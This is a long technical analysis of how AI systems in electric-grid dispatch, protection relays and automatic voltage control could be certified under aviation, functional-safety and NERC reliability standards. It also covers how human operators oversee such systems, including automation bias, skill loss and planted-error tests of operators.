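Better test design would help. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends repeated runs, separate scores for measures such as accuracy and rule-breaking, and minimum scores that the tester sets beforehand. This advice suits the grid just as well, because in a single average, a hundred good summaries could offset a dangerous switching error, and a pass mark chosen after the test is easy to adjust to fit the results.

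### What aviation and functional safety ask for

Aviation rules require that failures likely to destroy a large airliner occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take three billion hours without such a failure, and no test could run that long. For conventional software, aviation regulators have therefore relied heavily for decades on evidence about how developers wrote and checked it. Under the standard DO-178C, developers of the most critical software trace every requirement to code and show that their tests exercise each condition in every decision.

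This method does not work for neural networks. The same multiplications and additions process every input, so a few tests can run every line of a network's code. Testers would reach complete coverage but learn almost nothing about the weights.

In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed a replacement called learning assurance. The developer must define the conditions in which the model will operate and show that the training and test data cover them. The developer must also measure performance on separate data, check that small input changes don't cause large output changes, and monitor for inputs outside the defined conditions. The paper excludes models that keep learning while in use. In November 2025, EASA proposed formal specifications based on this work. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap similarly separates systems that stay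 fixed after training from those that keep changing.

Functional safety, the engineering of systems such as emergency shutdowns, starts from a target failure rate. Its general standard, IEC 61508, has four safety integrity levels. At level 3, a protective function that operates only occasionally must fail fewer than 1 in every 1,000 times it is needed. A tester could support that figure with 3,000 independent trials without a failure, which is feasible for a narrow function, but the standard also requires evidence about design and development. Its 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at level 2 and above.

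A 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, TR 5469, takes a less restrictive approach. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I: developers can apply existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards don't fully apply, but developers can identify additional measures that close the gap.
- Class III: no known set of measures is sufficient.

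EASA's approach would suit a neural network that helps with dispatch, because a utility could define the model's operating conditions by demand, weather and the lines in service. But careful data work is indirect evidence, and nobody yet has a long record showing how well it predicts failures. A general-purpose language model that controls breakers would probably belong in class III. If conventional software restricted it to a few harmless actions, most of the safety evidence would have to come from testing that software.

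## AI in dispatch, protection and automatic control

An AI system's mistakes are much less dangerous if something can catch them before they reach grid equipment. In dispatch, conventional software has a few minutes to check a plan by recalculating its effects. A relay has to act within hundredths of a second, so nobody can review its decision first. Some automatic controllers also respond at once, while others adjust their targets every few minutes. A certifier would therefore need different evidence for each function.

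| Function | Time for a check before the action | AI closest to live use | Main operating standards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dispatch | A few minutes | Forecasts that influence dispatch, and faster optimisation in trials | TOP-001, TOP-010, BAL-001 |
| Protection | Practically none | A neural network that helps relays time their reclosing, and software that optimises relay settings | PRC-004, PRC-005, PRC-027 |
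| Automatic control | From none to several minutes | A reinforcement-learning voltage agent in a Chinese control centre | PRC-012, VAR-001, VAR-002 |

### Dispatch: a model proposes and conventional software checks

Trained models already influence dispatch through forecasts, and researchers have also used them to speed up the optimisation. Alinson Xavier and Feng Qiu of Argonne National Laboratory, with Shabbir Ahmed of Georgia Tech, applied them to the related problem of choosing which plants to start for the next day. Their models learned from solved cases which limits were likely to matter and what a good starting plan looked like. A conventional solver then used this information to find a solution. It ran 4.3 times as fast on average and still guaranteed the quality of its answer. Without the guarantee, it ran about ten times as fast, with no loss of quality observed in their tests.

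A certifier could accept the version with the guarantee fairly easily, because a bad suggestion from the model would only waste time. The certifier would need much more evidence for the faster version, because the quality of its plan depends on the model.

A grid operator can also use a model to write the whole plan and conventional software to check it. Suppose a town uses 300 megawatts (MW). Plant A is cheap but far away, and its power reaches the town over two identical lines rated at 150 MW each. Plant B is expensive and is next to the town. The model's plan takes 200 MW from A and 100 MW from B.

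Each line would carry 100 MW, which is well within its rating. But the checking program also has to apply the N-1 criterion, so it removes one line from its model of the grid. The remaining line would have to carry all 200 MW, and the program rejects the plan. Plant A's output, P, has to meet both of these conditions:

P / 2 ≤ 150 with both lines in service

P ≤ 150 with one line out

The limit with one line out is stricter, so the program cuts A to 150 MW and raises B to 150 MW. If A costs $20 per megawatt-hour and B costs $50, the safe plan costs $10,500 an hour, or $1,500 more than the model's plan. A model trained mainly to cut costs may keep producing plans that fail the check.

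This arrangement makes certification much easier because the check is the same contingency analysis that control rooms already run. The check works regardless of how the model reached its answer, so an engineer can test it without understanding the model.

### What the check misses

The check can be wrong if its inputs are wrong, and it may share those inputs with the model. Suppose demand is 330 MW instead of the forecast 300 MW, and plant A supplies the extra 30 MW. The failure of one line would then put 180 MW on the other. The check approved the plan because it used the same wrong forecast as the model. A wrong line rating has a similar effect. If an overlooked switch limits each line to 130 MW, losing one line under the approved plan would overload the other by 20 MW.

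The program can also check an outdated version of the grid. PJM has to work out from companies' outage tickets when new equipment is about to be energised. Walter and colleagues describe an attempt to automate this task with machine learning. The best model balanced false alarms and missed cases fairly well, but the text needed different preparation for each company. PJM decided to leave the task to people. If a model did this job and missed a new line, the dispatch check might calculate flows without that line.

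The program's list may omit some failures. In the example, it removed a line but not plant B. If B failed, A would have to supply all 300 MW. The two lines could just carry that much, but A would need 150 MW in reserve. The program also checked only power flows. Sending 150 MW down a single long line might pull the town's voltage too low, and detecting that would require a fuller calculation.

The check can also come too late. If B can raise its output by only 5 MW a minute, it needs ten minutes to go from 100 to 150 MW, so a program that finds the problem five minutes ahead doesn't leave B enough time.

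Finally, a reliability check does not reject a plan for being too expensive. A plan with 50 MW from A and 250 MW from B would pass, even though it would cost $3,000 an hour more than the safe plan. This is mostly a matter for market monitors, but customers would still pay the difference.

### Data quality and alarms under TOP-010

NERC's standards already deal with part of the input problem. TOP-001 requires transmission operators to carry out a Real-time Assessment, at least every 30 minutes, of whether the grid is within its limits and would stay there after a failure. FERC and the ERO Enterprise's *Real-time Assessments* (2021) lists the inputs, including line and generator outages, equipment ratings and the limitations of protection systems. It also notes that an outside company may provide the assessment. Since the definition specifies inputs but not a method, a vendor's trained model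 could probably do some of this work.

NERC's TOP-010, *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities*, covers the quality of that work. Transmission operators and balancing authorities must have criteria for judging the quality of their real-time data, show that quality to the people on shift, and address problems with whoever supplied the data. A reading may be suspect because it is outside a set range, has not been updated for too long, or was entered by hand. Control rooms often mark such readings with a colour or a flag.

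These rules would help with a dispatch model if the model received the flags along with the readings. Many models require a complete set of numbers, so engineers fill gaps in the input with estimates. Without the flags, the model would treat an estimate as a measurement, even though the operator's screen showed a warning. A certifier should test this by feeding the model stale and missing readings and checking how its plans change.

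TOP-010 also requires transmission operators to judge the quality of the analysis. NERC's example criteria include whether the calculation converged (settled on an answer) and how well the results match the measurements. A conventional solver normally reports an error when it can't find an answer, which is a useful warning. A neural network always returns an answer, even when the inputs make no sense. A utility that replaced a solver with a neural network would lose that warning and would need another test, such as putting the neural network's answer back into the power-flow equations and measuring the error.

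The last requirement is that each company have a monitor that tells operators when the alarm processor has failed. The monitor must keep working if the processor stalls. A common design is a "heartbeat", a regular signal whose absence sets off a warning. A heartbeat would have exposed FirstEnergy's failed alarm program in 2003, but it wouldn't expose an AI filter that was running normally and had miscategorized an important alarm. To detect that, a utility could inject a known test alarm every hour and check that it reached the screen, though the filter might handle test alarms better than unusual real ones.

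Record-keeping is a weak point. The British Columbia edition of TOP-010 requires companies to keep evidence about the quality of their analysis for only a rolling 30 days, although auditors can ask for other proof that covers the whole audit period. Thirty days of records would be little help to an auditor checking how a model behaved in a storm two years earlier.

Another standard, BAL-001, measures results by scoring how well a balancing authority helps control frequency over 12 months. The minimum score is 100%. The Texas grid scored 177.2% in 2025, according to Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026). A poor dispatch model could lower the score, but a 12-month average can hide a very bad hour.

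A certifier of a dispatch model could reasonably ask for five things:

- a year of the model running beside the existing program, with the reason for every rejected plan
- tests of the checking program with deliberately unsafe plans, wrong ratings and old data
- a second source for the most important inputs
- separate results for storms, extreme temperatures and multiple outages
- a demonstration that the conventional program takes over when the model is late or its plan fails

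A year of five-minute intervals produces about 105,000 plans. If the check rejects one in 1,000, engineers have about 105 cases to study, which is manageable. A sudden rise in rejections would also be a sign that the grid has changed, which can happen quickly. Pandemic restrictions lowered weekday peak demand in PJM's territory by an average of 10.4% between March and May 2020, according to Walter and colleagues, and a model could not have learned to predict this drop from earlier data.

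### Protection: why there is no time for a second check

A relay can go wrong in two ways. It can fail to trip, which leaves a fault connected, or it can trip falsely, which disconnects equipment it should have left alone. Engineers call a relay dependable if it rarely fails to trip and secure if it rarely trips falsely.

Making a relay faster or more sensitive usually makes it more likely to trip when it shouldn't, and very secure settings, which guard against these false trips, tend to make it slow or insensitive. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (Hu, Mulawarman and colleagues, 2023), a report from a working group of the IEEE's relay committee, describes this trade-off.

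Protection acts too quickly for a relay's decision to be checked before it takes effect. On a high-voltage line, a relay typically needs about one cycle to recognise a fault, and the breaker needs two or three more to interrupt the current, for a total of around 60 milliseconds. A person takes about 200 milliseconds just to react to a light, so a false trip would take the line out before anyone could stop it. Waiting for a slower program to approve each trip would leave real faults on the line for longer, where they can destroy equipment or make generators lose step with one another.

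Several relays can still check one another at the same time. Suppose each has a 1% chance of missing a fault and a 1% chance of tripping falsely in a given disturbance, and their errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Missed faults | False trips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One relay | 1% | 1% |
| Two relays, either can trip | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two relays, both must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three relays, two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

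Voting among three relays improves both figures, but only if the relays fail for different reasons. Three copies of the same neural network would mostly make the same mistakes. One network voting with two conventional relays of different designs would be much safer.

A fault detector that decides once per cycle whether to trip makes about 1.9 billion decisions a year. At an error rate of one in a million, it would make about 1,900 false decisions a year on a single line. These would tend to come in clusters, because readings change little from one cycle to the next, but even a few clusters would be unacceptable. Research papers often report that a detector is 99% accurate on a set of test events, which doesn't show how often it would be wrong in continuous operation.

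### Misoperation rates and the three protection standards

NERC counts relay errors as misoperations, including failures to trip, slow trips and unnecessary trips. Texas RE's copy of the definitions excludes unnecessary trips that staff cause during on-site work such as testing. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) defines the misoperation rate as misoperations divided by total protection system operations.

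Texas RE reports a misoperation rate of 6.0% for Texas in 2025, up from 4.6% in 2024. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* gives a rate of 4.3% for the western grid in the last quarter of 2025, with 53 misoperations out of 1,223 operations. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* gives a rate of nearly 6% for MRO's region in the central United States in 2024 and projects a similar rate for 2025.

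Roughly one relay operation in 20 is wrong, even with conventional equipment that engineers understand well. This rate leaves out the times when a relay correctly did nothing, so it doesn't mean that relays are wrong 5% of the time. It also treats all errors alike, although WECC considers a failure to trip worse than an unnecessary trip.

WECC found that incorrect settings caused 41% of western misoperations in 2024, and that such cases had risen by nearly 60% in a year. Relay failures and malfunctions caused only 14%. AI software that helped engineers find bad settings would therefore address a bigger problem than software that replaced the relay.

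NERC deals with relay errors through three standards, one of which, PRC-004, applies after the event. When a breaker opens, its owner has 120 days to determine whether the protection misoperated. If it did, the owner must look for the cause and, after finding one, normally has 60 days to write a plan for correcting it. NERC's *PRC-004-6* excludes remedial action schemes and protective functions that act as controls during switching, so misoperation rates would provide little information about most AI controllers.

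PRC-005 sets the maximum time between maintenance tests at 12 years for a relay that monitors its own electronics and six years for one that doesn't. These long intervals are sensible for a device whose logic stays fixed. A neural network with frozen weights would also pass the same test 12 years later, even if the grid had changed so much that passing no longer showed the network would work correctly.

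PRC-027 accounts for changes on the grid by requiring companies to repeat their coordination studies, which check that the relay nearest a fault trips first, at least every six years. Alternatively, companies can compare fault currents with a baseline and redo the study where the current has changed by 15% or more. A certifier could similarly require the owner of a trained fault detector to retest it whenever fault currents or the share of solar power changed by a set amount, even if no one had altered the model.

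PRC-004 would be harder to apply to a neural network. If a conventional relay trips falsely, an engineer can often find and correct the threshold that caused it. A network has no such threshold, and retraining it with the new case might change its response to other faults. PRC-004 also lets an owner declare, after investigating, that it can't find a cause, and regulators should be reluctant to let that become the usual outcome for AI.

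### What machine learning does in relays now

Hu and colleagues describe two existing uses of AI in protection and seven emerging ones, and conclude that widespread deployment is still at a very early stage.

AI is already used in reclosing, the reconnection of a line after a fault. When lightning strikes one of a line's three conductors, some relays disconnect only that conductor. The two live conductors next to it can keep a weak "secondary" arc burning, and if the relay recloses before the arc goes out, the fault returns. Relays normally wait a fixed time before reclosing, but in the working group's example, a neural network estimates whether the arc has gone out.

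Timing the reclosing of a tripped line is a good first application for a neural network, because the network influences when the line comes back but not whether the relay trips. If the network is wrong and the line recloses onto an arc, conventional protection can trip it again. The extra fault stresses the equipment, but the harm is limited.

The other existing use is a program that searches for the best settings for distance relays, which estimate how far away a fault is. The working group tried it on a real grid with a 115-kilovolt line. Engineers can examine the settings for as long as they like before loading them into a relay, so the program is much easier to certify than a neural network that decides whether to trip. EPRI's agent has the same advantage because it changes relay settings only in study software.

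One emerging use is detecting high-impedance faults, such as a broken wire lying on dry ground. The wire may draw so little current that an ordinary relay can't distinguish it from normal demand, yet it can kill someone or start a fire. Southern California Edison has described a machine-learning program that uses smart-meter voltages to look for such wires and alerts staff. The wires are mostly on local distribution networks, which NERC's standards don't cover.

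Hu and colleagues argue against replacing relays that already work. They point out that a conventional relay is a simple classifier, since it calculates a few quantities from the current and voltage and compares them with thresholds. It is unclear, they argue, why a trained model using the same quantities should do better, or why anyone should trust one that uses abstract quantities with no obvious link to the physics. They criticize many papers for proposing replacements and ignoring how relays depend on one another.

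Their argument is strong for ordinary short circuits, where the physics is clear. It is weaker where the physical model is poor, as with arcing faults or grids full of inverters, and Hu and colleagues recommend machine learning as a complement in such cases. A machine-learning model may also combine familiar quantities better than an engineer would, but demonstrating this would require testing it on real faults, which are scarce.

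One emerging system was trained on 3,495 simulated events of seven kinds to classify disturbances. One of its tests used 81 real events, which covered only two of those kinds. By the 3/n rule, even a perfect score on those 81 events would be compatible with an error rate of nearly 4%.

Outages that could test a protection model are rare on any single line. Texas had 1.83 automatic outages per 100 miles of 345-kilovolt line in 2025, so a 50-mile line would have about 0.9 a year and would take around 330 years to reach 300. A certifier would need trials on hundreds of lines at once, with the model recording its decisions but unable to trip anything. Utilities would have to pool the results and recordings of old faults, and report failures to trip and false trips separately. The certifier should also measure the model's slowest response on the actual hardware, because a correct decision that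 arrives after 100 milliseconds may be useless.

### Automatic control: review before use under PRC-012

A remedial action scheme takes preplanned action, such as tripping a generator, when it detects what FERC quotes NERC's glossary as calling "predetermined System conditions". These schemes can prevent a blackout or, if they go wrong, cause one. NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), the standard known as PRC-012, therefore requires approval before a scheme goes into service. The process works like this:

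1. The owner gives the reliability coordinator the scheme's purpose, logic, settings and technical studies, and explains what would happen if it acted by mistake.
2. The coordinator reviews the scheme within four months, unless the two agree on another schedule.
3. The owner resolves any problems and obtains approval from every coordinator whose area is affected.
4. A planning coordinator re-evaluates the scheme at least every five years.
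5. After the scheme operates, or fails to, the owner has 120 days to analyse whether it worked as designed and had any harmful effects.
6. If anyone finds a deficiency, the owner submits a plan to correct it within six months.
7. The owner tests the scheme at least every six years, or every 12 if its failure couldn't cause serious problems such as cascading outages or voltage collapse.

The design must also tolerate the failure of any single component. If a malfunction sets off the scheme by mistake, the grid must remain stable, without cascading outages and with voltages and line loadings within their limits. If a component fails when the scheme is needed, the grid must still meet its normal performance requirements. Schemes with limited impact are exempt from these tests.

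NERC gave the review to reliability coordinators because they see the widest area and are less likely to have a stake in the scheme. It recommends a panel with experience of planning, operations, protection, telecommunications and equipment. To review an AI controller, the panel would also need someone who understands trained models, and coordinators may not have one. ERCOT, the coordinator for Texas, says that few of its staff are ready to develop or use machine-learning software.

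### Reviewing a reinforcement-learning voltage controller

One of the best-known trials of reinforcement learning in a real control centre began in late 2019 at State Grid Jiangsu, a large Chinese utility. Researchers at GEIRI North America, a State Grid research company in California, trained an agent to choose voltage targets for generators. They rewarded it for keeping voltages within limits and transmission losses low, and penalised it for overloading lines. The agent received a snapshot of the grid every five minutes and calculated the targets in less than a second. In tests on real snapshots, it corrected nearly all the voltage violations and cut losses by a few percent.

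These results are promising, but they come from calculations of how the grid would have responded. They are much weaker evidence about an agent in continuous control, whose actions would change the conditions it faces next. Five minutes is also long enough for a conventional program to check each proposal, as in the dispatch example.

PRC-012 might not apply to such an agent in the United States. NERC's definition of the schemes covered by that standard excludes ordinary generator controls, including voltage regulators, and the agent responds to the whole state of the grid rather than to a short list of predetermined conditions. Two other standards would apply. VAR-001 requires transmission operators to set voltage schedules, and VAR-002 requires generator operators to follow them and to report within 30 minutes if a voltage regulator's status changes. Neither requires anyone to approve the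 software that picks the voltage targets.

If a coordinator reviewed the agent under PRC-012 anyway, parts of the checklist would work well. The coordinator could ask whether a five-minute interval suits the problem, since it is fast enough for voltages that drift over an hour but far too slow for a collapse that takes seconds. The coordinator could also check for conflicts with other controls. For example, a neighbouring utility's controller might respond to each change by pushing voltage the other way, and the two could keep counteracting each other indefinitely.

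The checklist also covers whether the logic links the right actions to the right conditions. To check this for the agent, the coordinator would have to rely on tests or, if the network is small, formal verification.

Retraining creates the biggest problem. PRC-012 requires a new review for a "functional modification", such as a change in the conditions monitored, the actions taken or the logic. It exempts corrections of existing errors, as well as new trigger levels that need no other changes, so an owner can lower a threshold from 500 to 450 MW without a review. The Jiangsu researchers planned to retrain their system periodically. The owner of such a system could argue that new weights are only new trigger levels, or that retraining only corrects errors. NERC should reject both arguments and treat retraining as a change in logic, unless the reviewer has already approved limits on it.

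Later work covers faster control. A paper by Hu and colleagues includes a reinforcement-learning controller for a grid with a wind farm, tested on a simulated two-area network. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory trained a controller that disconnects customers to restore falling voltages, using simulated grids of up to 300 buses. This second controller would fit PRC-012 much better, because NERC's examples of remedial action schemes include centrally controlled load shedding at low voltage. It would also need stricter evidence, since a wrong action would cut off customers at once.

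### Run-time limits and fallback controllers

A coordinator can't list everything a trained controller might do, but conventional software can restrict what reaches the equipment. The simplest restriction keeps each setting within a range and limits how quickly it can change. Suppose a generator's voltage target is 1.02 times the nominal value, the permitted range is 0.98 to 1.05, and the target can move by only 0.01 at a time. If the controller outputs 1.08, the software first reduces this to 1.05, then applies the rate limit and sends 1.03.

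These limits make the fault tests in PRC-012 usable for AI. The reviewer can treat the whole model as one component that might malfunction and send the worst command the software allows. If the grid survives every command the software allows, the reviewer doesn't need to predict which one the model will send. The tests also have to cover repeated bad commands, since small steps in the wrong direction can add up.

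Limits on single devices aren't enough when a controller operates many. Ten generators could each raise their voltage by a permitted amount and together push a nearby substation over its limit. A better filter looks at the combined effect. If a is the set of changes the agent proposes, the software can choose the closest safe set, u, by solving

minimise ‖u − a‖² subject to v_min ≤ v + Su ≤ v_max

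where v is the list of present voltages and S describes how much each change affects each voltage. If the agent's proposal is safe, it passes through unaltered. Otherwise the software makes the smallest correction that keeps the predicted voltages within limits. The weakness is S, which comes from a model of the grid and may be wrong after a line trips. Engineers can leave a margin for this, at the cost of some performance.

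Strict limits can also be harmful. If voltage is collapsing and the agent correctly tries to raise a target from 1.00 to 1.05, a limit of 0.01 every five minutes would spread the change over 20 minutes. A certifier should therefore test the limits in emergencies as well as in normal operation, and check how often they overrode a good action.

Designers can build some safety into training instead. A penalty for unsafe actions makes them less common but doesn't rule them out. In 2021 a team led by Yuanyuan Shi of the University of California San Diego went further by restricting the form of a neural network so they could prove it would keep voltages stable. In simulations of local distribution grids, the network responded in a third less time than a standard linear controller, while ordinary reinforcement learning often left voltages unstable. The proof relies on a simplified model of the grid,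 so run-time limits would still be worthwhile.

If the agent's commands repeatedly exceed the limits, or its inputs are late, missing or outside the tested range, the system should switch to a simpler controller. For voltage, this could mean holding the last approved targets and letting the generators' ordinary regulators follow them. The switch has to happen while the simpler controller can still restore normal operation. A controller that can recover from a voltage of 0.95 per unit but not from 0.90 would fail if the system waited until 0.90 to switch. The system should then stay with the simpler controller for some minutes, because repeated switching could itself disturb the grid.

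Cassiadoro and colleagues list manual control among the features that control room staff expect from a new tool, in case it fails or behaves badly. Staff can realistically take over from a controller that acts every five minutes, but with one that acts in a fraction of a second, an automatic fallback has to work before they can step in. A utility can't be sure the fallback will work if it never uses it, and PRC-012's test every six years is too infrequent. The owner should force a switch to the fallback several times a year, including at least once when the grid is heavily loaded, and record how long the switch took and how far voltages moved.

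## The human operator as a safeguard

NERC's 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations says the operator should have the final say on actions an AI system generates. It describes three modes of use. In active control, the AI sends commands directly to the grid. As a co-pilot, it works alongside the operator, for example by preparing switching steps for approval. In decision support, it provides information or recommendations, and the operator does everything else.

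The principle that the human operator has the final say suits decision support but is hard to apply to active control. When a controller acts several times a second, the operator can only set its limits in advance and turn it off if necessary.

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and agencies in six other countries give similar advice in voluntary guidance on AI in industrial control. Their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends limiting how far AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop. It adds that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

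The argument for relying on operators has four premises:

1. The operator sees what the AI recommends before anything happens.
2. The operator knows enough to tell a good recommendation from a bad one.
3. The operator has time to do so.
4. The operator is accountable for the result, and so has a reason to be careful.

If all four were true, a utility could use a model that nobody had fully tested, because a trained person would stop its worst mistakes. How close they are to being true depends heavily on the task.

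### How much time operators have

The assumption that operators have time to check an AI's suggestions is most plausible for day-ahead planning. GridOptions, a tool from the Dutch grid company TenneT, suggests ways to relieve overloaded lines by changing how substations connect them. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that even simple changes could reduce line congestion by 10–20%, but that the tool covers only eight substations and is too slow for anything except day-ahead use. The tool offers several plans and leaves the operator in full control, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025). Because this planning happens a day ahead, staff have hours to compare the plans and run their own simulations.

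Human oversight is harder in real time. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes a dispatcher who monitors the grid at five-minute intervals and receives a recommendation with its predicted effect and the AI's confidence. The dispatcher can accept it, ask for an explanation, or run a simulation to look for another action. This process is sensible if the dispatcher sees an overload coming a few hours ahead, as the design intends, but much less realistic if a line has just tripped.

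The assistant in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) produced recommendations in less than a second, so the slow part is the operator's review, which faster AI wouldn't shorten. If a careful review takes three minutes, an operator can do 20 an hour. If the assistant made 60 recommendations an hour during a storm, the operator would have to ignore 40 of them or approve them without checking.

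Some events happen too fast for a human operator to review an AI system's response. NERC issued its May 2026 alert on data centres after seeing sudden drops in demand and large oscillations that happen within seconds, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026). An AI system that responded to these events would be in active control, even if the utility called it something else.

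A tool can at least show operators how much time they have. *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) describes an alarm tool from the National Laboratory of the Rockies that displays each alarm's priority and "action time". A certifier could compare the action time with how long operators take to check a recommendation.

### Automation bias

Operators may not check an AI system's output closely even when they have plenty of time. Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output over other evidence, leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the system fails to report.

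Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated the second kind of error in a 1999 experiment with students who monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some students had a computer aid that was usually right but failed to report six events that the gauges showed. Students with the aid caught 59% of these events, compared with 97% for students without it. FirstEnergy's operators made a similar mistake when their alarm program failed in 2003.

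Students in a laboratory have little reason to be careful, so results like this may exaggerate the problem for professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online participants who had no stake or expertise in the task, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four studies without evidence of bias all had experts doing tasks that fitted their work, and other studies of that kind found much weaker evidence of bias.

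This is encouraging, since grid operators are experts with a lot at stake. But according to the survey, harder predictive tasks can increase the bias, and predicting what an overloaded grid will do next is hard.

Some evidence suggests that experts add useful judgement. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) trained an algorithm on data from the Eastern interconnection. PNNL's *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024) reports that experts' confidence ratings predicted the algorithm's behaviour in ways that its own confidence scores could not. But rating an algorithm in a study is easier than catching its mistake while running a grid.

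A faulty meter can also give the operator and the AI the same wrong reading, just as wrong inputs can cause errors in both a dispatch model and the program that checks it. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against other sensors, but this works only if the utility has sensors that don't feed the model.

### A control-room experiment with AI support

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) report one of the more detailed recent experiments, which used a simulated chemical plant. They divided 92 people, mostly chemical-engineering students, into four equal groups. The first had a basic alarm system, the second also had alarm prioritisation, the third had both of these and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had all three and an AI tool that detected faults early and listed the steps to recover. Everyone faced three faults, and the analysis covered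 87 participants.

On the two easier faults, people with the AI tool reacted and recovered faster than those with only prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures. The third fault, which most resembled a grid emergency, set off a flood of alarms, and participants had to spend 18 minutes keeping a reactor from overheating. The tool gave the least measurable help on this fault. The AI group acknowledged more alarms, but its error rate was not significantly different.

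Alarm prioritisation alone seemed to reduce errors on the third fault compared with the basic system. That evidence is weak because the two groups were compared using 31 statistical tests, and one or two would be expected to look significant by chance. With only about 21 people in each of the last two groups, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit from the AI. It measured how well people managed with the tool but did not test how often they would catch bad advice from it.

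### Losing awareness and skill

An operator who mostly watches a tool work may lose situational awareness, which is an understanding of the grid's state and where it is heading. In a 1995 experiment on navigation decisions, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris found that people who had relied on full automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide after the automation failed. The loss of awareness was smaller when people had remained involved in the decisions. This is a good argument for tools that make the operator choose between plans, as GridOptions does, rather than approve a single one.

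Heavy reliance on AI may also cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when it fails. CISA warns of this but gives no measurements. The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. When doctors worked without the AI, the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards.

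The study was observational, so heavier workloads or differences between patients may explain part of the drop. But if skill loss explains most of it, a few months of AI use was enough to affect experienced doctors at a task they performed constantly. Grid operators rarely practise emergencies on the real system, so their skills may be more vulnerable. No comparable figures seem to exist for control rooms.

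### How decision support becomes active control

Suppose a tool gives an operator 20 recommendations per shift and one in 1,000 is wrong. The operator will see a wrong one about once every 50 shifts, or every three or four months. Almost every careful review will end in approval, so reviewing will start to feel like a waste of time.

The utility may then make approval easier by adding a button that accepts a recommendation with one click, and later one that accepts several at once. It may ask operators to write down a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. Because the work now takes less time, it may also cut a shift from two people to one. Each step is reasonable, and none changes the tool's official mode. But if the operator approves everything within two seconds, the AI is controlling the grid with a two-second delay. The legal argument that advisory tools fall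 outside the CIP standards would also become much weaker.

Holding operators accountable may not stop them from deferring to the tool, and can even encourage it. An operator who rejects good advice shortly before an outage will have to explain why, while one who accepts bad advice can blame the tool. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the opposite problem, in which a person takes the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled.

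Reliability standards put the main duty on the company. From 2028, Alberta's version of TOP-001, AESO's *TOP 001 AB 6*, will require the company that operates a transmission facility to act to keep its area reliable. This makes sense for AI because the company chooses the tool, the staffing and the time allowed for review. An auditor should therefore check both whether an operator clicked "approve" and whether the company made careful review possible.

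### Making oversight checkable

The simplest measure is how often operators override the tool. A rate of zero over thousands of recommendations is a warning sign, but a higher rate doesn't prove that people are catching mistakes. If a share r of recommendations is wrong, the operator rejects a share d of the wrong ones and a share f of the correct ones, then

override rate = rd + (1 − r)f

With 1% of recommendations wrong, two very different operators can have the same rate:

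| | Operator A | Operator B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 90% | 10% |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 1% | 1.8% |
| Override rate | 1.9% | 1.9% |

Engineers can separate the two by re-running a sample of accepted and rejected recommendations through contingency analysis afterwards. This takes a lot of work, and if the tool is rarely wrong, there will be few mistakes to study.

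Planting errors measures d more directly. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) used this method with simulated medical emergencies. Each participant received nine correct recommendations and three deliberately wrong ones, and knew that the system could make mistakes but not how often. Airport software similarly inserts images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff are checking.

A control room could plant one wrong recommendation per shift and use software that, if the operator approves it, blocks the action and tells them about the error. Someone who works 15 shifts a month would face 30 in two months. By the 3/n rule, catching all 30 would show with 95% confidence that the operator misses fewer than about 10% of errors like those. The errors have to be plausible. They also have to be rare, because people who know a quarter of the advice is wrong will probably check it more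 carefully than people using a tool that is almost always right. Utilities shouldn't plant errors during real emergencies, so they would need a simulator to measure how well operators review advice under pressure.

An approval after two seconds is hardly a review, so the software could also flag approvals that are faster than the shortest time engineers think a check could take. A flag is better than a forced wait, which could delay an urgent action. The tool should never treat a lack of response as approval. If grid conditions change before the operator decides, the recommendation should expire and the tool should calculate a new one.

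Slow approvals don't prove much either, since the operator may have been on the phone. Amazu and colleagues suggest using data that control systems can already record, such as which displays an operator opened and which alarms they acknowledged. These records don't require eye trackers, but they are hard to interpret. An operator who opens many displays could be thorough or lost. An earlier study that Amazu and colleagues cite used such data, along with speech, to classify the workload of control-room crews and was right only 61% of the time.

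Simulator drills without the tool are the best way to detect skill loss. Before introducing the tool, a utility could measure how long each crew takes to return the simulated grid to normal limits. It could then repeat similar drills every six months with the tool switched off. If the typical time rose from 18 minutes to 27, the crew would still meet the 30-minute limit but would have lost most of its margin. Other drills should have the tool fail halfway through or give convincing but bad advice.

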